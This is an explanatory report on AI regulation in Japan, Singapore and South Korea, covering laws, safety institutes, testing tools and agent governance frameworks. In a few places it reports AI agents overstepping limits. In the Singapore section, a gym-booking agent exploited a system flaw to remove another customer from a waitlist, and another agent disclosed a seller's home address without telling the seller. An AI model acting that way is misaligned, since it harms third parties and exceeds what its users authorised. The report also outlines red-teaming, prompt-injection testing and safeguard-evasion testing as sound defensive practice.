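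Japan deliberately kept its regulation light. In December 2024 an expert panel recommended a law that would let the government ask Japanese and foreign companies for information, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). The panel also warned that too much regulation could hold back innovation, and wanted legal restrictions only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily. The government's AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) added in a summary that many people in Japan were anxious about AI and that the country lagged behind others in developing and using it. Oversight was therefore partly meant to make people more willing to use AI.

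### What the Act requires

Parliament passed the Act in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Article 1, in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), describes AI as a foundation of Japan's economy and society and aims to promote its development and use. Article 3 lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement among the possible results of misuse, and calls for transparency and other measures in response.

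The Act also creates an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters in the Cabinet. The Prime Minister chairs it, with the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the AI minister as deputies and all other ministers as members. The headquarters drafts a national AI plan and coordinates the ministries. It can request documents and explanations from public bodies and, where particularly necessary, ask anyone else to cooperate. This gives AI a high political rank, but the headquarters is a committee of ministers, not a regulator with inspectors.

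One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) notes that only Article 7 really concerns companies. The article covers anyone who develops or provides AI products and services, or uses AI in a business. These companies should try to use AI actively, and they must cooperate with the government's measures. The Act does not define cooperation or attach any consequence to refusing it. Article 8 sets milder duties for citizens, who should try to deepen their interest in AI.

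Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to enforcement. It directs the government to gather information about AI, analyse cases where misuse has infringed people's rights, and consider how to respond. The government can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures".

Suppose an app lets users make fake nude images of real people. Officials could ask the company how it filters requests and how many complaints it has received. If they found the filter too weak, they could advise the company to improve it. But if the company refused, the Act would not let them search its offices, switch off the feature or impose a fine.

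Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan* says the government may also disclose relevant information publicly, so it might still be able to embarrass a company. Article 16 does not expressly mention naming companies, so this power presumably rests on the phrase about other necessary measures.

### Pressure from publicity, contracts and other laws

Publicity works best against companies with a reputation to protect in Japan. A bank or phone maker would probably change its product to avoid a public warning from the Cabinet, but the foreign operator of an obscure image app might not care.

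Public contracts give companies that hope to sell to ministries another reason to follow official guidance, though they have little effect on companies that sell only to consumers. The government has made its own generative AI service, GENAI, available to about 180,000 employees, and it adopted guidelines on buying and using generative AI in May 2025. It also wants its purchasing to make AI in Japan more trustworthy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026).

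Older laws still apply when AI is involved, and some of them are binding in a way the AI Promotion Act is not:

- Privacy. The personal information law restricts how companies handle people's data. A 2026 amendment lets them pass on personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics. It also introduces penalties for breaking the conditions of that exemption.
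- Copyright and voices. Rights holders can rely on copyright law, and the government is preparing guidance on the unauthorised use of people's voices. It is also considering changes to the law on unfair competition.
- Products. Self-driving vehicles and drones come under transport and aviation laws. Officials have drafted a guide to civil liability for harm involving AI, which should help victims and companies work out who has to pay.

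These laws cover many ordinary harms, but they do much less about a general-purpose model that could help someone plan a cyberattack, because no particular person's data, work or safety may be at stake until the attack happens.

### The guidelines beneath the Act

Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. The headquarters adopted a general guideline on the appropriate development and use of AI on 19 December 2025, and ministries have prepared more specific documents consistent with it. One Asia Lawyers warn companies not to assume that they need do nothing because the Act has no penalties. In their view, the guidelines cover what the law leaves open and set the standard that companies follow in practice.

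The AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and industry ministries first published in 2024, is the most useful document for companies. It divides responsibilities among those who develop AI, provide it as a service or use it in their work. Developers, for example, should check that their training data contains no personal data, confidential information or copyrighted material.

Version 1.2 of the guidelines, published on 31 March 2026, added AI agents, which make the division of responsibilities harder to apply. If a travel company's agent books and pays for the wrong flight, the fault might lie in the model, in the way the travel company connected it to the booking system, or in the customer's instructions. The guidelines can recommend precautions to the developer, the travel company and the customer, but they cannot determine who owes compensation.

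### The Basic Plans of December 2025 and July 2026

The Act also requires the government to publish a Basic Plan for AI. The Cabinet adopted the first on 23 December 2025, with the slogan "Trustworthy AI" and the ambition to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Its most concrete safety commitment was to strengthen the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). The plan called for the government to roughly double the institute's staff immediately, have it evaluate AI models and improve its understanding of the risks they pose.

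The government replaced the plan in less than seven months. In June 2026 it published a draft revision that highlighted cyberattacks using AI, with models such as Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The Cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July.

The July plan still favours wide use of AI but gives more weight to the dangers, including AI agents that might find and attack weaknesses in computer systems without human help, and single malfunctions that spread into large failures. In response, the government promises faster investigations under Article 16 and a continuous review of the rules, including the AI Promotion Act.

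The plan also gives J-AISI a more ambitious role. The institute is to evaluate highly capable frontier models proactively to help prevent threats to national security. It should also collect information on models' cyber capabilities and on AI incidents abroad. The plan calls for more technical staff but does not repeat the promise to double the workforce or set another target.

A less conspicuous passage that may matter more describes a procedure the government intends to create for feeding evaluation results into the ministries' rules, guidelines and daily work. If the procedure works, a worrying test result would at least reach an official responsible for acting on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that link too weak in Britain.

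### A small institute with many partners

The government set up J-AISI in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. The Cabinet Office and 12 other ministries and agencies, including those for defence, policing, health and transport, help direct its work. Its partners are five research and technical organisations, including the host agency.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) had about 30 staff, including part-timers, in March 2026, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The report puts the British institute at about 200 staff and the American one at about 60. J-AISI's staff work in six teams covering planning, guidance, technology, security, international standards and the practical use of AI.

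According to the status report, AI specialists are scarce everywhere, and limits on civil service pay and conditions make them harder to recruit. J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization", and its partners have different rules for handling information. The report says these layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly, which is a serious handicap for a body meant to keep up with frontier AI.

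J-AISI mainly produces guides for business. The Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety explains what to check in an AI system, and the Guide to Red Teaming Methodology explains how to plan and run red-teaming. The institute revised both in March 2025. The evaluation guide now covers systems that handle images and sound as well as text, and the red-teaming guide includes detailed procedures and reports from a trial on a prototype.

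Companies struggled to turn this advice into tests because doing so took specialist knowledge and a lot of trial and error. In September 2025 J-AISI therefore released a free, open-source evaluation tool with sample data, and the following month it recruited about ten companies to suggest improvements. It has also published guides to incidents, data quality and the job of a chief AI officer.

A working group founded in March 2025 tries out safety evaluations in business. More than 30 organisations take part, in subgroups for robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard). Each subgroup picks practical cases and reports what it learned. J-AISI staff also help write international standards, including one on how to assess AI systems. Unlike UK AISI's work, most of this work is for ordinary businesses that build or buy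 AI.

### Testing a clinic's chatbot for leaks

J-AISI's definition of AI safety includes protecting privacy so that nobody uses personal data inappropriately. Privacy is also one of the subjects a company can check with the evaluation guide. For example, a software firm could use the guide to check privacy in a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their clinic appointments.

1. The firm turns the general aim into something it can test: can a user get the chatbot to reveal another patient's details?
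2. It fills a test database with invented patients, so that a leak during the test harms nobody.
3. It writes 200 prompts. Some ask for a patient's details directly, some pretend to come from a worried relative, and others hide an instruction inside an uploaded document.
4. It runs the prompts and counts the leaks. If the chatbot reveals details six times, the leak rate is 6 ÷ 200 = 3%.
5. Its red team then examines the whole system, including the link to the booking database, and looks for routes that the prepared prompts missed.
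6. The firm fixes the faults, repeats the tests and keeps a record of the results.

The best fix here would be outside the model. If the booking system checks who the user is and sends the chatbot only that person's record, the chatbot can't reveal anyone else's. Training the model to refuse suspicious requests is less reliable. Even if the repeated test produced no leaks in 200 independent attempts, the true leak rate could be as high as about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200, at 95% confidence), which is far too high for medical data.

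Japanese AI law sets no pass mark like the one Chinese chatbots must meet, so the firm decides what result is good enough. It doesn't have to show the results to J-AISI either. The method is good and free to use, but a careless firm can skip the testing altogether.

### Does J-AISI test frontier models?

In March 2026, J-AISI had no British-style programme for testing models before deployment. Its status report lists work on the misuse of frontier AI as a future task, to begin after the institute has built an environment for independent evaluation. By then the institute had joined its foreign counterparts in testing models, and it had signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025.

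J-AISI has shown signs of progress since then. An official working group's outline from November 2026 describes it as evaluating the safety of AI models, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). These evaluations could range from a simple question set to a full examination of a frontier model, and the description does not establish that developers give J-AISI access before release. In the spring, the institute had about 30 people, many of them busy with guides and standards, so it could hardly have matched the British programme. Its capacity now depends on how many specialists it has hired since.

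### The Hiroshima process

Japan has influenced voluntary AI rules abroad more than the testing of frontier AI systems. In 2023 it chaired the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, which launched the Hiroshima AI Process that May after its summit in the city. By October the G7 had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems.

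The code has 11 voluntary points. Among other things, it asks developers to look for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, protect those systems from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. The G7 later extended the principles, which are also voluntary, to everyone who designs, provides or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth on digital literacy and sharing information about risks.

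In December 2024 the G7 completed a reporting scheme to show how companies apply the code. Organisations fill in a standard questionnaire, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers on its website. Twenty-five organisations, including nine Japanese companies, had submitted answers by March 2026, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

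Because all participants answer the same questions, readers can compare companies and see which ones avoid a subject. But companies write the answers themselves and choose whether to take part. The scheme is open to developers worldwide but has only 25 participants, more than a third of them from the country that launched it.

The process has had more effect on Japan's own rules. The Strategy Council's summary recommended that the national guidelines follow the process, and Article 13 requires guidelines in line with international norms. The questionnaire could also help companies meet legal requirements. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary has proposed that reports under the Hiroshima scheme count towards any legal reporting duty, so that companies don't have to write a separate report for each country.

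### The case for soft law and the companies that refused

Supporters of soft law, meaning guidance without legal force, argue that it suits a technology that changes every few months. Japan's experience partly supports them. The ministries updated the business guidelines within a year to cover agents, and the Cabinet replaced its Basic Plan after a new kind of model appeared. DDG's *Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act*, a French lawyer's commentary, adds that the approach avoids overregulating a young market and may attract investment and research. But legislation is not always slow. Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act about five months after the panel recommended a law.

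The same commentary notes the objection that the model lacks enforceable rights and ways to hold companies to account. A firm can ignore the guidelines, decline to answer the Hiroshima questionnaire and turn down official advice without being fined under the Act.

Some companies have already not cooperated with government investigations under Article 16, according to the working group's outline as reported by 日本時事新聞. The outline does not name the companies or the investigations. Article 7 says that companies must cooperate, so their failure to do so shows fairly clearly that the duty is too weak to rely on. It also weakens the case for soft law, because officials need information from companies to know whether the voluntary guidance is working.

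The 2024 expert panel accepted legal rules where voluntary action was not enough. There is now a good case by that test for a binding duty to answer the government's questions, though not necessarily for regulating every use of AI.

### The proposal to add penalties

The working group began discussing changes to the Act on 28 October 2026 and circulated its outline three weeks later. On 27 November a government panel outlined a draft bill, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government wants to complete the bill and submit it to parliament early, but for now the Act has no penalties.

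The working group would keep the policy of promoting AI and leave most risks to existing laws and guidelines. Its proposal covers AI that people could use for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI that might cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. Providers of sufficiently capable systems would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer official requests for information. The government could recommend further measures and then order them.

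The working group wants the penalties to be "indirect". If a provider had poor safeguards, officials would first have to demand a report or order an improvement, and the provider would face a penalty only if it failed to comply. South Korea's fines work in a similar way. This approach gives companies a chance to correct mistakes, but the penalty may come after the harm.

Foreign services would be covered once people in Japan used them to a certain extent. The group is considering an exemption for specialised systems with little risk, and it is wary of placing the same duties on a company that only builds another firm's model into its product. It has not yet set a capability threshold. In its papers, it compared the EU and American compute thresholds but did not choose a number for Japan.

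The size of the penalties is also uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections and up to a year in prison for individuals. The working group's earlier outline did not include these figures, and they could change before parliament votes. A fine of that size would be about 30 times South Korea's maximum but still minor for a leading AI developer, which would find the inspections and the risk of prison harder to dismiss.

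AI companies disagree about how far the law should go. Anthropic's subsidiary told the working group that voluntary efforts were "insufficient" and supported government oversight of frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google warned against rigid rules and opposed duties that apply before a company releases a model. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that rules that did not reach foreign providers would put the burden on domestic ones.

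The outline would also give J-AISI a larger role, though how large is undecided. That role may matter as much as the fines. Officials don't need to know much about AI to punish a company for refusing to send a report, but they need people who understand frontier models to judge whether the safety measures in the report are any good.

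## Singapore's voluntary frameworks, testing tools and AI Safety Institute

Singapore has no general AI law, and companies are not fined for ignoring its AI guidance. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that promotes and regulates the technology and media industries, publishes model frameworks for companies to adopt. Japan's business guidelines work similarly. Singapore has put more effort into providing companies with software, test instructions and accredited outside testers so that they can check whether an AI system behaves as the guidance recommends.

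### From loan decisions to AI agents

IMDA and the country's privacy regulator published the first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and revised it a year later. They wrote it mainly for systems that help make decisions about people, such as whether to offer a loan. They advised companies to supervise a system more closely as the likelihood and severity of its possible harm increase.

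A framework for generative AI followed in 2024. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes it as an expansion of the earlier framework. It covers nine subjects, including training data, incident reporting, outside testing and ways to trace where generated content came from.

On 22 January 2026 at Davos, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched a framework for AI agents. South Korea's AI law took effect the same day. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry, MDDI, called the framework the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It does not call for the developer of the underlying model to submit anything to the state.

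### Limits on access and autonomy

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four dimensions: limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

The first dimension depends on the difference between what an agent is allowed to do (its action-space) and how far it decides for itself what to do next (its autonomy). An agent that follows a strict script but can send payments has little autonomy and a large action-space. A research assistant that plans its own searches but can only read one database has more autonomy and a smaller action-space. IMDA asks companies to consider both, along with the factors below, before they choose a task for an agent.

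| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Data | Public information | Customers' personal details |
| Permissions | Reading a database | Changing it |
| Reversibility | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the company |
| Autonomy | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Exposure | A knowledge base run by trusted staff | The open web |

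The company then restricts the agent to the tools and data it needs. A coding assistant with up-to-date documentation, for instance, may not need web search. For routine work, the company can make the agent follow a written procedure. The company should also be able to take the agent offline, and should run risky tasks, such as executing code, in an isolated environment.

Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that the company can trace what it did. Employees should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. IMDA admits current login systems make this difficult. Most are designed for one person with fixed permissions, but an agent may act for several people at once or create other agents to help it.

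Access limits are probably the most dependable part of the framework, because even if an attacker tricks the model, the agent can't delete a database it has no permission to change.

### When a person should approve

The second dimension concerns accountability. A company that deploys an agent remains responsible for it, and should use its contracts with suppliers to settle who handles security, performance and data protection. Within the company, IMDA recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

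- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that the user has set, such as purchases above a certain price

The requests should be short and clear, because people who receive too many of them, or pages of raw logs, stop reading. People also tend to trust a system that has worked well so far, which researchers call automation bias. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the May 2026 update suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.

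Suppose a reviewer accepts 396 of an agent's 400 proposals and spends about three seconds on each. The agent may be nearly always right, or the reviewer may have stopped checking. The company could find out which by slipping in some proposals it knows are wrong.

IMDA concedes that people can't continuously supervise every agent when a company has many. The other two dimensions partly address this. Before deployment, the company tests whether the agent completes its tasks, asks for approval when it should, uses the right tools in the right order and copes with errors. It repeats the tests many times because an agent may behave differently on each run. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has only about a 39% chance of appearing in 500 runs (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

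The company then releases the agent gradually, perhaps to experienced staff first. Software monitors the agent for warning signs, such as attempts to open forbidden files, and can halt it until someone reviews the problem.

Users should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training, including practice in the basic tasks that agents have taken over. The May update adds that a company may otherwise have nobody able to do the work by hand when the agents fail.

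### The Dayos help desk and other case studies

The update, version 1.5, came out on 20 May 2026 and incorporated feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). It also added more than ten case studies. The clearest is from Dayos, a Singapore automation company whose agent handles internal IT requests. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* explains that Dayos rates each type of request by its severity, its reversibility and how practical human oversight would be, and that this rating determines what the agent may do.

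1. An employee has forgotten a password. The possible harm is low and the company can reverse a reset, so the agent does it alone. Staff audit these actions biweekly.
2. A request carries moderate risk and the company could only partly reverse a mistake; repairing a faulty laptop setting might be an example. The agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but waits for a person to approve it.
3. An employee asks for access to restricted files. A wrong decision could do serious damage, so the agent may not change permissions at all and a person has to deal with the request.

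The system saves human attention for the requests that need it, but it depends on putting each type of request in the right tier. The password reset could be misplaced because the company can reverse the reset itself, but not the theft of data by an impostor who requested it. An audit days later would come too late to prevent that theft, so the agent also needs a reliable way to check who is asking.

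Other companies chose different controls. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, by default asks before it edits files, runs commands or uses the network. It also explains complicated commands in plain English. A person must approve any command that its monitoring flags as suspicious, even one they had approved in advance.

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without external tools. It used that period to set up central logging and test its safeguards against attacks. Workday, which sells personnel software, shows users the reasoning of an agent that helps screen job candidates. This benefits the recruiter more than an applicant whom the agent has ranked low.

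The cases show that companies can put the guidance into practice. They are much weaker evidence that it prevents harm, because the companies volunteered and, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann, the cases describe the controls without giving error rates from before and after their introduction. The firm isn't neutral, because its head of technology contributed to the update.

### AI Verify and Project Moonshot

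IMDA and the privacy regulator launched AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit, in 2022. Companies use it to assess a system against 11 principles, including transparency, safety, fairness and human oversight.

Most of the assessment is a review of the company's processes. Staff answer questions about how they manage the system and attach evidence, such as a risk assessment or a record of who approved the training data. This review covers all 11 principles, while software tests cover only three: fairness, robustness and explainability (whether someone can tell which inputs influenced a result).

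A lender could use AI Verify to test a model on past applicants who repaid their loans, 500 men and 500 women. If the model approves 450 of the men (90%) and 400 of the women (80%), the fairness test shows a gap of ten percentage points. The lender runs the toolkit on its own computers and decides whether that gap is acceptable. A completed report does not certify that the system is safe or unbiased.

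The original software tests suited models that predict a category or a number, so they were little use for chatbots. Project Moonshot, released in 2024, provided tests for language models. Like UK AISI's Inspect, it runs a chosen set of prompts through a model and scores the answers. It also helps with red-teaming by automatically rewriting prompts to try to get round the model's safeguards.

Compared with Inspect, Moonshot is aimed more at companies that build products on someone else's model. Both Moonshot and AI Verify are open source. IMDA has since extended AI Verify's process review to generative AI.

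### From the assurance pilot to the starter kits

A good score on a general benchmark may be a poor guide to how a particular product performs. In February 2025 IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI, including a hospital and a bank, with 16 specialist testing firms.

That May, the foundation reported that the risks worth testing depended heavily on how the organisation used the system. A hospital that uses AI to summarise medical records, for instance, should worry more about a missing allergy than about rude language. Suitable test data hardly ever existed in advance, so the testers had to create it with help from people who knew the work. Testers who checked only the final output could miss faults in earlier steps. Many testers saved time by using a second language model to grade answers, but people had to check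 the grades.

The pilot was small and its participants volunteered, so it can't show how common these problems are. But it revealed practical difficulties that written principles tend to omit. IMDA continued the work in a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

IMDA also turned its testing advice into a starter kit for applications built on language models. A draft from May 2025 focused on four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data, and prompts designed to defeat safeguards. IMDA released the kit in January 2026. A second kit, for agents, followed on 14 October. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel were among more than 20 companies consulted.

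IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited the case of an agent in Australia whose user had asked it to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have passed that agent. The new kit has four steps, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), and a company could apply them to a booking agent like this:

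1. Identify the risks. One is that the agent changes another customer's booking.
2. Design a test. The company builds a copy of a booking site with a full class, invented customers and a deliberate security flaw.
3. Analyse the results and the logs. The agent fails if it exploits the flaw, even if it gets the place.
4. Monitor the agent in use, and repeat the test after changes to the model or its tools.

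A company that lacks the skills to do this can hire one of five testing firms that the AI Verify Foundation has accredited: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The foundation examines their technical competence, operations and finances. Accreditation lasts one year and covers only particular kinds of testing, so a firm that is good at attacking chatbots may not be qualified to assess a medical system.

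Accreditation should make it harder for incompetent testers to win business, but it does less to address the problem that a tester's client usually wants a favourable result. Singapore's AI testing community is also small. One of Resaro's chief executives praised the agent framework in the ministry's launch statement, nine months before the foundation accredited the firm.

### The AI Safety Institute at a university

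Singapore's AI Safety Institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre, a national research centre at Nanyang Technological University. IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave the centre S$50 million from October 2022. That grant also covers the centre's other research and began before the government designated the centre as the safety institute in May 2024, so it isn't comparable with UK AISI's annual budget.

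The Digital Trust Centre lists the institute's four initial areas of work as testing and evaluation, safe design and deployment of models, content assurance, and governance and policy. Content assurance covers questions such as whether people can tell where an image came from. According to the Singapore AISI, the university centre leads the research in partnership with IMDA and provides scientific advice for the government's AI policy. Its researchers contributed to the kit for testing agents, and Singapore has led joint tests with other countries' institutes.

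Like the British and Japanese institutes, Singapore's has no regulatory powers, and it does not license AI products. The foundation accredits commercial testers, and IMDA is mainly responsible for writing the frameworks. IMDA also works directly with large developers. In June 2026, for example, it announced a partnership on AI safety with Microsoft (CNA, *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership*, 2026).

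This arrangement gives the institute access to academic researchers. If they found something alarming, IMDA could add it to its guidance, but a company could still ignore the guidance unless its system broke a law.

### Data, banking, online safety and elections

Several binding laws apply to AI, though none covers AI as a whole. The Personal Data Protection Act restricts how companies collect, use and disclose personal data, including for training and running AI systems. The regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore or S$1 million, whichever is higher. People who suffer loss from a breach can also sue.

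Banks and insurers face closer supervision. On 7 October 2026 the central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines that cover all financial institutions and all types of AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls throughout an AI system's life apply from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on AI agents (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

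Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself. But MAS licenses and inspects financial institutions and considers their compliance when it assesses their risk, so a bank would be unwise to treat the guidelines as optional. The institutions are also accountable for AI they buy from others, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

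Online safety law mostly concerns what people post. IMDA can order social media services to block especially harmful content, such as child sexual abuse material, for users in Singapore, whether or not it is AI-generated. A law passed in November 2025 provides for an Online Safety Commission to help victims of abuse such as harassment and the sharing of intimate images, and gives victims new grounds to sue.

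A 2024 amendment to Singapore's election law bans online election advertising that has been generated or altered with AI or other digital tools to realistically show candidates saying or doing something they did not say or do. The ban lasts from the formal call of the election until the polls close. Officials can order people and platforms to remove the material, and a social media company that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million. The ban doesn't cover obvious cartoons or convincing fakes of people who aren't candidates, though these may break other laws.

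None of these laws requires a frontier developer to show that a model can't help with a cyberattack or escape human control.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

The 60 companies that commented on the agent framework, the dozen or so case studies and the five accredited testers are evidence of interest, mostly from large companies and the testing industry. They don't show how many businesses in Singapore follow the guidance or whether those that do cause fewer accidents.

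Supporters of the voluntary approach expect companies to follow the guidance largely because of commercial pressure. Singapore is a small market that depends on foreign trade and investment. Strict local rules might lead foreign suppliers not to sell there, while respected tests could help companies based there to sell abroad. Rajah & Tann argue that early adopters will find it easier to win the trust of users and regulators. Guidance can also change quickly, as it did when IMDA updated the agent framework after four months.

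The argument is fairly convincing when the buyer would suffer from a bad system. A bank that must answer to MAS for a supplier's AI has good reason to demand test results, which gives suppliers that want the contract good reason to provide them. In this case, the regulator creates much of the market pressure by making the buyer responsible.

It is less convincing when the harm falls on someone other than the agent's customer, such as the person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list. Another agent gave a Canadian seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without telling the seller. Neither victim could have chosen a safer product. Under the framework, each organisation decides whether the risk remaining after its precautions is tolerable, even when other people bear it.

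Following the framework is voluntary, but victims have some legal protection because organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law points out. That protection is difficult to use because, as in Britain and Japan, it may be unclear who was at fault, and the companies involved hold the logs that would help to settle it. The framework recommends keeping logs and giving users a contact, but it creates no right to see the logs and no compensation scheme.

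In October 2026 the government said that existing guidelines applied to the risks of AI agents and that it was reviewing the safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). Teo's ministry was studying stronger measures for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). By then it had received no reports of an unsupervised agent carrying out a cyberattack on a Singapore government agency.

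Parliament returned to the subject on 4 November, when the MP Tin Pei Ling raised a motion on a national digital identity infrastructure. Jasmin Lau, a minister of state, replied that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and other countries on safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026). A reliable identity for each agent would help an injured person find out whom to sue, but they would probably still need the agent's logs to win. A legal duty to keep logs and disclose them after an accident would cost companies far less than a licence for every agent.

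## South Korea's AI Basic Act and the safety institute it provides for

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places legal duties on AI companies and lets a ministry fine those that ignore them. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as the world's first economy-wide AI law to apply in full, since parts of the EU's AI Act have yet to take effect.

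Most of the Act promotes the AI industry. The contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) includes support for start-ups, data centres, training data and skilled workers. Only six of the Act's more than 40 articles (Articles 31 to 36) set out companies' main duties.

Much of the detail is outside the Act. The President signed the Enforcement Decree on 21 January, one day before the law took effect. According to the law firm Baker Botts, notices from the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which enforces the Act, rank below the decree, and guidelines rank below the notices. The guidelines show how the ministry interprets the law, but Park points out that they do not bind the courts.

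### An unfinished law

The government first planned an AI law in 2019. An early version lapsed in 2024 after rights groups and the National Human Rights Commission opposed a clause that would have let companies introduce AI first and face regulation later. The next National Assembly dropped that clause, merged nineteen bills and passed the Act on 26 December 2024. The Assembly also renamed "high-risk AI" as "high-impact AI".

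Lawmakers knew the text had gaps. The chairman of the Assembly's judiciary committee wanted to pass it first and amend it later, even if that meant setting off "with the passenger doors open". In April 2025 one member proposed delaying enforcement for three years, but the science committee did not support her bill. The ministry chose to narrow the law through the decree and guidelines and to postpone most penalties.

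Park, a law professor in Seoul, gives the most detailed account of that narrowing, but he also takes part in the debate as a member of the presidential council that has asked for changes to the Act. The ministry helped fund his research.

### Notice and labelling for generative AI

Article 31 contains three duties for companies that provide AI products or services:

- They must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI.
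- They must indicate that generative AI produced an output.
- If AI-made sound, images or video are hard to distinguish from the real thing, they must make this clear to users. For works of art, they may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

The second and third duties largely overlap, which Park attributes to a drafting error. The decree makes the first easy to meet by letting a company give notice on the packaging, in its terms of use, in a manual, on the screen or on a sign in a shop.

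The labelling rules depend on whether content stays inside the app that made it. For example, while a user views a generated picture in the app, a logo or a line of text on the screen is enough. Once the user can download or share the picture, the picture itself needs a mark. The mark can be visible or machine-readable, such as hidden data in the file, but a company that uses a hidden mark must also add at least one visible or audible notice. A realistic fake video needs a mark that people can recognise without software.

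The Korean law firm Shin & Kim explains that the duties apply to the company that delivers an AI service, not to the people who use it. Someone who makes a fake video with such a service and posts it on social media therefore has no labelling duty under the Act. Park considers this the main gap, because such users make most deepfakes. They can also crop out a visible logo. He thinks hidden watermarks would work better, but only if social media platforms and AI developers agreed on how to detect them.

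The draft decree also exempted AI that a company uses solely for its own internal business, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. This exemption is sensible for a tool that sorts office emails but harder to defend for one that makes decisions about customers.

### What counts as high-impact AI

An AI system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and a company uses it in one of the areas that the Act names. The translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists them:

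- energy supply and the production of drinking water
- health care services and medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests
- judgments that strongly affect a person's rights or obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- transport
- public bodies' decisions, such as who qualifies for a service
- the assessment of pupils up to the end of secondary school

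The decree can add other areas. Before it provides the product, a company has to check for itself whether both parts of the definition apply. If it is unsure, it can ask the ministry, which may consult a committee of experts. The draft decree gave the ministry 30 days to answer, according to The Asia Business Daily.

A company that provides high-impact AI must take five measures under Article 34:

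1. Make and operate a plan for managing risks.
2. Explain, as far as is technically feasible, the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to train it.
3. Make and operate a plan for protecting users.
4. Put people in charge of overseeing the system.
5. Keep documents that prove it has done all this.

The ministry's guideline divides these into 23 items, including regular inspections, staff training and a way to switch the system off. Companies must also "endeavor" to assess a system's effect on people's basic rights before providing it. Skipping this assessment carries no penalty, but public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

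### How the guidelines narrowed the category

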